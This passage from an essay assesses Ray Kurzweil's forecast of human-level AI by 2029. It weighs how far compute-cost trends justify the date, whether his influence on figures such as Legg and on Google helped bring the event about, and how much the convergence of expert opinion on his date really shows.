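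Human-level AI in 2029 would prove Quiggin's general scepticism wrong, but it would also weaken the argument he was criticizing. Computing power per dollar has grown much more slowly than Kurzweil assumed. If AI arrives on time anyway, the exact rate mattered less than both men thought, and larger budgets and better algorithms compensated for the slower growth. Kurzweil could claim part of that, since he expected software to improve too, but he couldn't claim that the trend in computing power per dollar had given him the right year.

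### Whether the forecast helped to cause the event

Some of the people who built modern AI had read Kurzweil, including Legg, whose company DeepMind is among the most likely to build human-level AI by the date Kurzweil forecast. Kurzweil also worked in the industry himself, joining Google in 2012. In an October 2024 conversation with Diamandis, he recalled that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to invest in a company he had started two weeks earlier, and that Page offered to buy it instead. Kurzweil's team at Google worked on language and created Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails.

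If the book persuaded talented people to work on AI sooner, or investors to fund it, Kurzweil would be partly responsible for a hit. That would be an achievement, but a different one from predicting the future accurately, because a persuasive forecaster with no insight into AI could have had the same effect.

The forecast may have encouraged people to try things a few years earlier, but its effect on the date was probably small. Legg was already interested in AI, and Google had commercial reasons to work on language whether or not Kurzweil was there. Other researchers would have had cheap graphics chips and the text of the Web in any case.

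His influence may matter more for how people interpret the agreement among forecasters. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that the median expert was moving towards his date while his own forecast stayed the same, and he offered this as support for it. Some of those experts had changed their minds because AI improved, which is evidence for his forecast. Agreement is much weaker evidence when it comes from the others, who had been hearing "2029" for a decade or more from Kurzweil or his readers.
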